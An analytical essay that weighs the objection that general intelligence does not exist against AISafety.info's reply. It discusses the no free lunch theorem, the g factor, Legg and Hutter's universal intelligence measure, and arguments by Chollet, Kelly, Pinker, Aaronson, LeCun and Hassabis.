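# The objection that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and AISafety.info's reply

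## What the objection says and how AISafety.info answers it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can apply its intelligence to about as wide a range of domains as humans can. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Many people who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, describe the danger in these terms. Some critics argue that intelligence is not a single general capacity, in people or in anything else, so "AGI" and "superintelligence" don't refer to anything coherent, and the dangers attributed to them aren't real.

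Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." Gopnik argues that different kinds of problems require different cognitive abilities, which can interfere with one another. For example, the rapid change in young children's minds makes them quick, flexible learners but poor long-term planners. Gopnik considers AGI little more than "a very good marketing slogan".

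AISafety.info is a public question-and-answer site that lists 60 pages under the tag "Objections". It grew out of Stampy, an interactive FAQ from the team around Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. Volunteers write and edit the answers and build the software, according to AISafety.info's *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*. The answers are short and assume little prior knowledge. They mainly cover the risk of extinction from future AI that acts in ways its designers did not intend. AISafety.info's *What is this site about?* commits the writers to representing all the major positions where researchers disagree.

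### The site's reply

The objection appears in AISafety.info's *What are the "no free lunch" theorems?*, which is listed under "Definitions" in the site's index. The article reports that "some have argued" that these theorems make fully general intelligence impossible and that worries about AGI are therefore overblown, but it names nobody who holds this view.

The mathematical result behind this is that no learning or search method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. Suppose a method sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to guess the third. Each opening pair begins two of the eight possible strings, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so any guess is right for one and wrong for the other. Every fixed rule therefore scores four out of eight, which is what coin-flipping scores on average. The rule "repeat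 the last digit", for example, succeeds on 000 and 111 but fails on 001 and 110.

AISafety.info's quickest reply is that the argument proves too much, because it would make human intelligence impossible as well. This works against a critic who credits people but not machines with general intelligence, but it does little against Gopnik, who denies it to both. The reply also blurs the difference between human intelligence and what the theorem rules out, which is a mind that beats the others on average over every conceivable problem. The copy of the article that AISafety.info posted to the Effective Altruism Forum lacks this reply, and the case is no weaker without it.

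The better reply is that "all possible problems" includes sequences of pure noise and sequences designed to trick the method, while our universe is far from maximally random. If the world produces 000 and 111 much more often than 001 and 110, then "repeat the last digit" beats guessing, because the strings it gets wrong rarely occur. AISafety.info grants that no system could perform well in every possible universe, but answers that AGI has to perform well only in ours. Humans have already exploited our universe's structure for research and development, despite the theorem.

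This seems to be a decisive answer to the theorem, but it doesn't establish that AGI is possible. The universe could be full of structure and still require separate methods for physics, diplomacy and protein folding, with little in common between them. AISafety.info also maintains that the theorem won't stop artificial systems from exploiting the universe's structure far more effectively than humans do. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that anyone can build such a system.

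A footnote to the article cites the researcher David Dalrymple, who observes that if the standard is worst-case performance over all problems, a brute-force search already meets it, so the standard is trivial. The footnote also gives the example of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method for predicting any environment that a computer program could generate. It runs every computable function and averages the predictions. This takes only five lines of pseudocode to write down, though no physical computer could carry it out. At the other extreme, a program that solves tic-tac-toe is also easy to write. The hard problems, and most of the questions people care about, lie between total generality and total specialisation.

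AISafety.info's definition of AGI falls in that middle region. *What are the differences between AGI, transformative AI, and superintelligence?* defines AGI by a range of domains similar to the human one, or more concretely as a system that can do any economically productive task a human can, possibly after some training on the job. It notes that some people already apply the term to Gato, a DeepMind model that handles many tasks with a single network, but that most reserve it for systems with at least human-level general competence. For superintelligence, it uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which refers to "virtually all domains of interest". AISafety.info's *Human-level is not the limit* says explicitly that such a system could not solve every problem, though it would far outperform people in fields including science, engineering, strategy and persuasion.

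AISafety.info expects that before AI reaches human level at every task, it will probably be vastly superhuman at some important tasks while still weaker than people at others. For example, a system might program better than any human but struggle to write a good novel. The same page includes a proposal by the researcher Richard Ngo to treat generality as a matter of degree, measured by how long a system's tasks would take a person. A "1-second-AGI" can do most of what a human does in one second, such as recognising the objects in a picture, and a "1-month-AGI" can do most of what takes a human a month, such as developing a new app.

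AISafety.info concedes a good deal about vocabulary. *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* acknowledges that there is no universally agreed definition, and *What is intelligence?* relays a suggestion to stop using the word "intelligence" for machines and talk instead about a system's capabilities, competence and generality. A critic who dislikes the word might welcome this, but the suggestion still treats generality as something a system can have, so the site concedes very little to the objection.

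### What "general intelligence" can mean

The phrase "general intelligence" has three common uses, and people often treat an argument against one as an argument against the others.

In discussions of AI risk, general intelligence usually means the capacity to learn and solve problems across a wide range of domains, including ones the mind was not built for. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter surveyed about 70 definitions of intelligence and condensed them to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" (Mind Matters, 2025). *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on extinction risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the idea by comparing humans with other animals. A peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale dives miles below the surface. Humans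 have flown faster and dived deeper in vehicles they designed, although their ancestors lived neither in the sky nor in the deep ocean.

Breadth in this sense comes in degrees. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, couldn't play checkers. The methods behind AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, could with some modification also play record-breaking chess and excel at Atari games, but they couldn't go to the store and buy milk. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies also acknowledges that there is no mature formal theory of generality, and no agreed way to count environments or challenges in order to measure "wider range". This is a real weakness in the concept because it makes close comparisons between two systems hard to settle, but a human being is still clearly more general than Deep Blue.

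Psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean something else, the g factor. This is a statistical factor that summarises the tendency of people who score well on one mental test to score well on others. Charles Spearman, who introduced it, found that pupils' marks in French and English correlated at 0.67, and that their French marks correlated at 0.88 with a common factor calculated from all their results. The g factor describes differences between people. If everyone in a town had exactly the same abilities, their scores would never differ, so there would be no correlations and no g factor, yet each of them could still learn chemistry, carpentry or law.

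A common factor in test results also doesn't establish a general ability to learn. Phones with faster chips do better on nearly every speed test, so a statistician could extract a common factor from the results, but no one would conclude that the phones can learn new subjects. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a LessWrong post, similarly warns against inferring generality across all domains from a correlation among human abilities. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, Steven Pinker calls the concept of general intelligence meaningless and clarifies in the next sentence that he does not mean g.

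Universal intelligence is the ability to do well in every possible environment or on every possible problem. Nobody has it, as a simple example shows. Suppose someone picks a long random string, runs it through a secure hash function (a scrambling procedure that is practically impossible to reverse) and publishes only the output. A slip of paper with the original string on it contains the answer, but no general mind that fits inside the physical universe could recover the string without seeing the slip. Humans fail at this problem and have still sent probes to other planets, so the lack of universal intelligence is no evidence against breadth. It is also no evidence against g, because a correlation between French and English marks doesn't depend on anyone's ability to reverse a hash.

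The LessWrong article *General intelligence* calls it a textbook fallacy to conclude that no general intelligence exists because no perfectly general intelligence exists. This fallacy, also known as the nirvana fallacy, is to reject something real because it falls short of an ideal. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the same distinction between general and universal intelligence in December 2025 when replying to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*.

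### Two arguments under one slogan

Two different arguments can lead to the conclusion that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and Gopnik's remarks contain both. One is that no single type of intelligence can do everything, which concerns how much any mind can do. The other is that different problems require different abilities, which concerns what a mind consists of. The technology writer Kevin Kelly separates the two in a list of claims that The New Atlantis reproduces. One item denies that humans have general-purpose minds, and another denies that intelligence is a single dimension.

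The argument that every mind is specialised applies to humans as much as to octopuses and chess programs. Each mind fits the problems of its own way of life, and people seem general to themselves only because they judge by the problems they are good at. LeCun and the AI researcher François Chollet both hold versions of this view, Chollet in an essay excerpted in *Wisdom Of The Week* (2017). If the argument is based on the no free lunch theorem, it counts only against universal intelligence, and AISafety.info's reply is enough to answer it. But the argument can also be based on observation of actual minds. It then challenges the idea that a mind can be broadly capable, and a point about averages over all possible sequences does not help much.

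A different argument is that intelligence consists of many abilities that don't add up to one quantity, so "smarter than humans" has no scale to refer to. This sets no limit on how much a mind can do. Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel accept the argument in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) but still speak of general intelligence, by which they mean the ability to reach many different goals in many different settings. They say no single number captures it without arbitrary choices. AISafety.info's example of a superhuman programmer who can't write a good novel is consistent with this view.

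The two arguments are independent. A chess engine is highly specialised, yet a single rating sums up its strength quite well. A machine made of a thousand separate programs, one for each human occupation, could do everyone's job without having a single level of intelligence.

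## The argument that every mind is specialised

In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet published an essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which people build an AI slightly better than themselves at solving problems, that AI builds a better one, and so on until humans are far behind. Chollet's argument against it starts from the claim that intelligence is situational, meaning that a brain works only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He concludes that nobody can make a mind arbitrarily more intelligent by improving the brain alone. He compares this to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which doesn't by itself raise output.

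On this view, an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus, and a human's in being human. Chollet doubts that a newly made human brain would survive more than a few days in an octopus's body, because it has built-in expectations of grasping hands and of eyes on a moving head. He also says that children who grow up in the wild can no longer learn language when they return to society. He argues that most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions.

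Chollet also makes a mathematical argument in the essay. He says the no free lunch theorem proves that general intelligence can't exist, because no method can beat chance across all possible problems.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is correct, but in the earlier example of three-digit strings, every rule is right on four of the eight strings only because all eight are equally common. If each digit instead repeats the one before it with probability 0.9, then 000 and 111 together occur 81% of the time, and 011 and 100 together another 9%. "Repeat the last digit" is right on all four, so it succeeds 90% of the time. The opposite rule succeeds 10% of the time, and coin-flipping still succeeds 50% of the time.

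AISafety.info's answer to the theorem relies on the same point, which two people made against Chollet within days of each other in December 2017. In his blog post *Quickies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem a trivial statement about random instances of a problem and thought it a bad sign that anyone would cite it on the limits of AI. He found some valuable criticisms in Chollet's essay, but nothing close to a proof of the impossibility claimed in its title.

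Eliezer Yudkowsky answers the argument in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) by comparing several ways of predicting coin flips. One predictor always gives heads a probability of 73%, which is ideal for a coin with that bias and poor for most others. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. It starts at 50%, moves to 5/6 after four heads in a row, and reaches about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. Within a couple of hundred flips it predicts the 73% coin about as well as the specialist does, and it can also learn to predict a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. On a fair coin it soon settles near 50%, so it loses little accuracy by being flexible.

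A person is more general than Laplace's rule. If the flips repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, the rule's estimate of the probability of heads approaches one-third, while a person spots the cycle and predicts each flip with near certainty. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that no physical computer could run, would learn any pattern that a short program can generate. Each of these predictors does well in a wider range of environments than the one before, so it makes sense to call one more general than another, even though none of them beats chance on pure noise.

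Coin flips are a simple domain, though, and a world full of patterns might still need a separate method for each subject. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, looked for structure that different subjects share. They measured it with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short loop can print them. Most strings can't be compressed much, and at most one in 512 can be produced by a program ten or more bits shorter than itself. A dataset drawn uniformly from all possible datasets is therefore almost always noise, on which learning is impossible, whereas real datasets compress well.

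The researchers then took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged them as images, and trained convolutional networks on them, which are designed for pictures. The tables had no spatial structure, but the networks still learned, and the researchers derived mathematical guarantees that accounted for most of their accuracy on unseen cases. This is good evidence that a learning method can carry over to subjects it wasn't designed for. It is weaker evidence about minds, because classifying rows of a table is very different from tasks such as diplomacy.

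Chollet's examples of real minds don't depend on the theorem, and Yudkowsky answers them separately. He argues that humans solve a much broader problem than octopuses do, which is why humans have walked on the Moon. He leaves open whether the part of the human brain that controls movement could adapt to eight arms, but he expects that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, just as they learn to drive cars. He compares children raised in the wild to the visual system, which fails to develop properly without light early in life. Human children have almost always grown up around other people, so evolution had no reason to produce a brain that could develop without them. That seems right to me as far as it goes, since what a brain needs to develop is little evidence of the range of things an adult can learn.

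### LeCun, Hassabis and universal intelligence

Yann LeCun said on *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck (2025) that human intelligence is highly specialised and that people's impression of being general is an illusion, according to The Decoder. His example was chess, which he thinks humans play terribly because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves.

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors developed the view in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess compared with other humans but not with the best computers. Writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly hard. In the same way, they argue, people feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots. They also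 accuse their opponents of circular reasoning for defining generality by what humans can do and then using humans as the model of it.

The charge of circularity is fair against anyone who says that humans are general because they can do everything humans do, but it does not apply to the sense of "general" that most writers on AI risk use. Generality in that sense is about how many things a human can learn to do, and Carlsen's defeats by computers only show how well a human can do one of them. If anything, the example should worry people who think humans are hard to surpass, because the best human player has spent a lifetime on chess and still plays far worse than a machine.

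Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he claims that the brain's basic design could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and today's large AI models both approximate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. He also finds it remarkable that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess and the Boeing 747.

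Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, but argue that even if brains are, people have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Neither side's abstract argument settles much. A 1980s home computer with unlimited memory and time could also run any learning program, so the Turing-machine comparison doesn't distinguish a general mind from an ordinary computer. But almost all possible problems are patternless, and every finite mind handles only a sliver of them. Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue are alike in that respect. Yet if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers stepped in. This example comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence*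 (2007), which turns the idea of doing well across all environments into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning anything that chooses its next action on the basis of what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward, so a game of chess or a coin-guessing contest can be an environment.
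- E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program could describe, provided the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, in bits.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity. An environment of 10 bits has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one of 20 bits about one in a million.
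- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted sum of its results.

The no free lunch theorem doesn't apply, because simple environments count for more than complex ones, so agents can get different scores. Deep Blue scores very low because it collects a lot of reward in one fairly complex environment and little elsewhere. A crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, because it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every possible environment and every possible future before it acts, gets the highest possible score, but nobody can build it.

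Nobody can calculate the scores exactly either, because no program can work out K for every environment. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that the score depends on the programming language used to measure complexity, and that environments of 100 bits or fewer almost completely determine it, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. These are serious problems for anyone trying to compare a human with a particular AI system. Goldfeder and colleagues object instead that no finite system could perform strongly across all computable environments. That is true, but a scale can rank agents even if none comes near the top.

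In place of AGI, they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do and also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. They leave open what counts as useful.

This is a strange conclusion for a critique of general intelligence, because a system that could learn to beat people at everything they do would be at least as impressive as AGI on AISafety.info's definition, and probably more so. The authors disagree with many AGI researchers about how to build it. They expect specialised systems to perform better, because training one system on many tasks can make it worse at each of them, and they write that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry. But they also allow for systems that send each task to a specialised component, and such a system could do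 everything a single general mind could do.

### What human achievement shows

Hassabis's remark about chess and the 747 uses the same reasoning as the earlier comparison with falcons and whales. Natural selection can't have prepared humans specifically for chess, aviation or deep-sea diving, so humans must have some capacity that extends well beyond the problems it evolved to solve.

But no individual has done any of these things alone. Chollet points out that a gifted person 10,000 years ago probably spoke a single language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems using aids such as technology. Human intelligence, they write, has not changed much. If brains stayed roughly the same while people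 went from walking to flying, accumulated culture explains most of the change. Building an airliner also takes thousands of specialists, none of whom could do it alone. The falcon comparison is therefore more direct evidence of a civilisation's breadth than of any one mind's.

However, culture doesn't explain why humans have airliners and chimpanzees don't. As Yudkowsky says, a chimpanzee is also part of a larger system, yet humans became much smarter than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees raised in human homes don't grow up to be engineers. Humans also had to create their culture, since there was nobody to learn it from. And although the people who build an airliner are specialists, most of them could have learned a different specialism, such as flying, diving or law, if they had grown up elsewhere.

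I think a more modest version of the argument holds. An individual human contributes a broad ability to learn from other people and occasionally add something new. That is still general intelligence in the sense that matters here, but less than the falcon comparison first suggests.

It is also unclear how much a mind needs culture to excel. MIRI's reply to Chollet cites AlphaGo Zero, which started with no human games, played against itself for three days and surpassed everything people had learned about Go. It also cites a game in which Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with help from four chess masters. These cases show that pooling human effort doesn't always beat a single strong mind. But board games have fixed rules and instant results, whereas a scientist often has to wait for an experiment. In any case, an AI could draw on human culture by reading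 what people have written.

### Chollet's later definition

Chollet's position changed within two years. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he describes general intelligence as a spectrum rather than something a system either has or lacks. He also accepts that the no free lunch theorem's assumption about problems doesn't fit our universe.

A tic-tac-toe program that checks every possible game is at the bottom of the spectrum. It doesn't generalise at all, since it never encounters a new situation. An image classifier that can tell cats from dogs in unfamiliar photographs generalises locally. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would generalise broadly. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019, Chollet attributed this ability only to humans and possibly some other species.

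He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across some range of tasks, given its starting knowledge, how much practice it had and how different the new situations were from the old ones. If two systems begin with the same knowledge and get the same practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Culture counts in this comparison as part of the experience that a mind turns into skill.

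On this definition, skill alone isn't enough, because developers can produce it by training a system on large amounts of data. OpenAI Five trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions had found reliable ways to win. The system was limited to 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

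Chollet still considers humans highly specialised. He compares the mind to the body, which evolved for running on the savanna and can also climb Everest and swim the Channel, but would be useless on Venus. People are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest computer methods. They can solve shape-packing puzzles in two dimensions, but struggle in three and can't solve them in four.

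But he no longer treats this as a reason to think machines can't be more general than people. He sees no reason in principle why human efficiency should be the upper limit, and writes that future systems might generalise better than humans or across a wider range of tasks. He does reject universal intelligence as a research goal, because any measurement has to start from a chosen range of tasks. He chose human tasks, and designed a set of unfamiliar puzzles called ARC to test ability across them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test like this may end up measuring aptitude for one type of puzzle.

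More recently, Chollet has argued that intelligence has a ceiling. In a post quoted and disputed in Alex Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet calls intelligence a "conversion ratio" and compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, because past a certain point there is little left to improve. Efficiency could have such a ceiling without limiting what a machine can achieve. An AI that learned no more efficiently than a person could still think much faster, remember far more and run as thousands of copies.

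## The argument that intelligence is many abilities, not one quantity

Chollet calls intelligence a conversion ratio, which treats it as a single quantity that a mind can have more or less of. Other critics deny that such a quantity exists. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) makes five claims against the expectation that superhuman AI will take over. Two of them concern general intelligence. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept", and that human minds are not general-purpose and AIs won't be either. The other three concern how far and how fast AI could go. He thinks that human thought will be expensive to reproduce in other materials, that no dimension of intelligence is infinite, and that intelligence is only one factor in progress.

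Kelly objects to a view he finds in Nick Bostrom's work and among technical people generally, that intelligence is a single quantity, like loudness, with small animals at the low end and geniuses at the high end. He argues that if this were right, zoologists should be able to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel by intelligence, but they have no measurement for doing so. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person, but it is dim in other ways. Calculators and search engines are similarly uneven in their abilities.

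On the second claim, Kelly argues that the human mind occupies a corner of the space of possible minds, because evolution shaped it for survival on one planet. He grants that engineers could build a Swiss-army-knife mind, but says it would do many things passably and none of them very well, since "You cannot optimize every dimension." He predicts that AIs will exceed people in many dimensions but that no single AI will do everything people do better. He compares this to physical machines, which as a class have long beaten humans at running, lifting and cutting, although no one machine beats an average person at every physical task.

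### Three abilities, and two thousand

A small example shows how much of this is right. A capability profile is the list of a system's levels of ability, one for each kind of task. Suppose three systems have these scores:

| System | Mathematics | Persuasion | Planning | Total | Total with mathematics counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 5 | 17 | 26 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
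| C | 10 | 9 | 9 | 28 | 38 |

B is ahead of A if every ability counts equally, but A is ahead if mathematics counts twice. Kelly is right about pairs like this one, because there is no answer to which is smarter until someone chooses the weights, and people with different purposes will choose differently.

C scores higher than A and B on every ability. If the weights are w₁, w₂ and w₃, C's lead over A is w₁ + 6w₂ + 4w₃ and its lead over B is 6w₁ + w₂ + 3w₃, and both are above zero for any positive weights. One profile dominates another when it is at least as high on every ability and higher on some. We can establish dominance by comparing systems on each ability separately, without deciding how much persuasion is worth a point of mathematics.

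However many dimensions intelligence has, "smarter than humans" can still be meaningful. The phrase doesn't clearly apply to a squirrel, which exceeds humans in some abilities and falls short in others, but it does apply to a machine that does everything better. Kelly's prediction that there will never be such a machine relies on the comparison being meaningful, since otherwise the prediction could not turn out to be false.

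Strict dominance is a demanding test, since a machine that beat people at everything except wine tasting would fail it. *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, on the website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, deals with such cases by comparing two siblings. It may be hard to say who is smarter if one composes better music and the other writes better novels, but it seems silly to insist that they are equally smart if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand. If each skill is given a weight and all the margins are the same size, the first sibling would come out ahead only if the single skill counted for more than the other two thousand combined.

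The weakness of this argument is that it depends on how skills are counted. Writing could be one skill or several hundred, depending on who draws up the list, and a critic could cut two thousand skills down to a few dozen. The same page also has an argument that doesn't depend on a count, which is that to judge the practical impact of AI, it is enough to see whether AIs will surpass humans at skills of immense practical importance.

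Kelly expects that no machine will get as far as C because of his maxim about trade-offs. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post replying to Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, accepts the maxim but denies that humans are anywhere near the limit it sets. The human brain must fit through a birth canal and run on very little energy. Its neurons are already close to the size at which random misfiring becomes a serious problem, and evolution selected it partly for getting on in a group, which can reward being likeable over being right. These constraints are a fair answer to Kelly's question about what evidence there is that humans are not already at the maximum. A trade-off may prevent any machine from being both the best possible mathematician and the best possible negotiator, but a machine could fall short of both ideals and still outdo every human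 at each.

Kelly still holds that intelligence is a compound. In *The Periodic Table of Cognition* (2025), he used ChatGPT to draw up 49 candidate elements of it, coloured by how well engineers can reproduce each one. *Three Modes of Cognition* (2026) reduces the main ingredients to knowledge reasoning, a sense of the physical world, and continuous learning. Kelly writes that language models already greatly exceed humans in the first, have only some of the second, and lack the third. He therefore treats the comparison between humans and machines as meaningful, and a developer could use his list to plan what to work on.

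### Pinker's gadgets and superpowers

Steven Pinker calls intelligence "a contraption of gadgets" in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which he adapted for Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*. The gadgets are pieces of software that hold or acquire knowledge of how to pursue particular goals in particular domains. People come equipped to find food, make friends and bring up children. Programmers can give a computer some of these abilities and others that people lack, such as sorting millions of accounting records. Pinker thinks it is a mistake to treat intelligence as a "miraculous elixir" that, in sufficient quantity, solves any problem. He also calls AGI "barely coherent" and says he knows of no projects to build one, but this is out of date because leading AI companies now openly aim to do so.

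He also argues that a mind has to learn about the world one domain at a time, by forming and testing explanations, so running an algorithm faster won't produce understanding. He developed this argument in an exchange with Scott Aaronson, published on Aaronson's blog as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). In it, Pinker defines intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment" and concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. For example, a basketball tactic that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose. He suggests that it doesn't matter whether the best driverless car would also make a good babysitter.

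This argument is too quick to infer different intelligences from different knowledge. A student who qualifies in medicine and later retrains as a tax lawyer needs two almost unrelated bodies of knowledge, but acquires both with the same brain. Pinker's definition explains what makes a particular action intelligent, whereas the dispute over AGI is mostly about the capacity to acquire the knowledge for many kinds of action. That capacity could itself consist of many specialized mechanisms.

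Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence and offered the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. He said that, given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours. Pinker replied that Einstein was not brilliant in many areas, including quantum physics and world affairs, where he thought only a world government could save humanity. He also argued that thinking a thousand times faster helps little when the space of possible theories grows exponentially, and that it would not speed up particle accelerators or clinical trials.

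Aaronson answered that the AI has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through that space by construction, and the speed-up comes on top of it. Pinker's point about experiments is stronger, because the need for experiments would limit how much faster science could go. His point about Einstein's blind spots shows only that the fast Einstein would not surpass everybody at everything. It would still match the historical Einstein at everything and work faster. Aaronson also adds sped-up copies of John von Neumann, Srinivasa Ramanujan and Jane Austen. Such a collection of specialists could outperform humanity in most fields without any elixir of intelligence.

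In a second round, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022), Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. He argued that no single physiology called "superpower" produces flight, X-ray vision and super-strength, even though anyone can list these powers and would recognise a being that had them all. Nobody will gain them all by taking more steroids, and engineers use different technologies to build machines that fly and machines that detect X-rays.

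The comparison is a good argument against treating intelligence as one substance, but it doesn't show that one machine can't have many powers. An aircraft with radar and infrared cameras can fly, see through cloud and see in the dark, using three unrelated mechanisms. Aaronson similarly replied that a nineteenth-century sceptic of the computer could have asked why anyone would imagine a single device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing hard sums. He also pointed out that Pinker had conceded part of the argument. If people could recognise a superintelligence when they saw one, the idea is coherent, and the disagreement is about whether anyone can build it.

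On that question, Pinker argues from cost and difficulty. Nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which people predicted decades ago, never arrived because they would be very hard to make and hardly worth having. Driving looked easy and attracted huge investment, yet in 2022 he thought AI was still years if not decades from surpassing human drivers, and "everything" includes many tasks at least as hard. This is a serious reason to expect slow progress, though the driving example soon became dated. In February 2026 Kelly, who shares Pinker's view of intelligence, wrote that Waymo's cars drive better than people do.

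In a 2023 interview quoted in *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI* (2023), Pinker said that we have, and probably always will have, "devices that exceed humans in some challenges and not in others." Like Kelly's forecast, this predicts that no machine will exceed humans at everything, and the "probably" is appropriate. Pinker was still arguing about AI risk in autumn 2026. He published *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) in September, and Alexander, a blogger, replied in October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). In November, Pinker returned to the topic of intelligence in a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

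### What the g factor shows about people

Sarah Constantin pointed out an apparent inconsistency in Pinker's position. Pinker defends the g factor, the common factor in people's mental test scores. It accounts for a large share of the differences in people's scores on nearly every intelligence test, and it correlates with physical traits such as the thickness of the cortex. If g measures something real, Constantin asked, why couldn't a machine have far more of it than any human?

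Pinker answered that g describes differences within the narrow human range and is "completely irrelevant to AI". Better swimmers may also be better fencers and shooters on average, so a pentathlon score is a meaningful number, but one can't learn from it how bodies work.

A simple example supports him. Suppose people differ in ten small, independent abilities, numbered 1 to 10, which all vary by the same amount. Test X draws equally on abilities 1 to 6, test Y on 4 to 9, and test Z on 1, 2 and 7 to 10. The correlation between two tests is the number of abilities they share divided by six, which gives 0.5 for X and Y, 0.5 for Y and Z, and 0.33 for X and Z. Because all three correlations are positive, a statistician can extract a common factor, even though no ability is used in all three tests. Actual test results may still have a single cause. Pinker suspects that g reflects the general health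 and efficiency of the brain. But the correlations alone can't establish this, and even if he is right, such a cause would be a property of neurons rather than a faculty for solving problems.

In the comments on a_e_r's *What Do AI Safety Pitches Not Get About Your Field?* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that writers on AI often miss the distinction between two things psychologists mean by intelligence. One is the set of cognitive abilities that all humans share, and the other is the differences between individuals that IQ tests measure. General intelligence in the sense of g refers to those differences. Miller says that treating it as a distinctive human faculty is "a serious misunderstanding of the last 120 years of intelligence research" and leads people to picture a superintelligence as somebody with an IQ of 900, though it is unclear what such a score would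 mean.

Another commenter replied that AI researchers use a different definition, and quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who judges intelligence by how well something's actions serve its aims, given what it perceives. By this definition, even the bacterium *E. coli* is slightly intelligent, because it swims for longer when it senses more glucose. Miller agreed that this definition was closer to the shared abilities than to g. The criticism therefore applies to loose talk about machine IQ, but not to the broad capacity to learn that writers on AI risk usually have in mind.

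Test scores are an equally poor guide to that capacity in machines. Pinker notes that by the 1970s a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any human, and that old-fashioned AI programs could easily beat people at vocabulary and analogy questions. Such scores would suggest other abilities in a person, but those programs could do nothing else.

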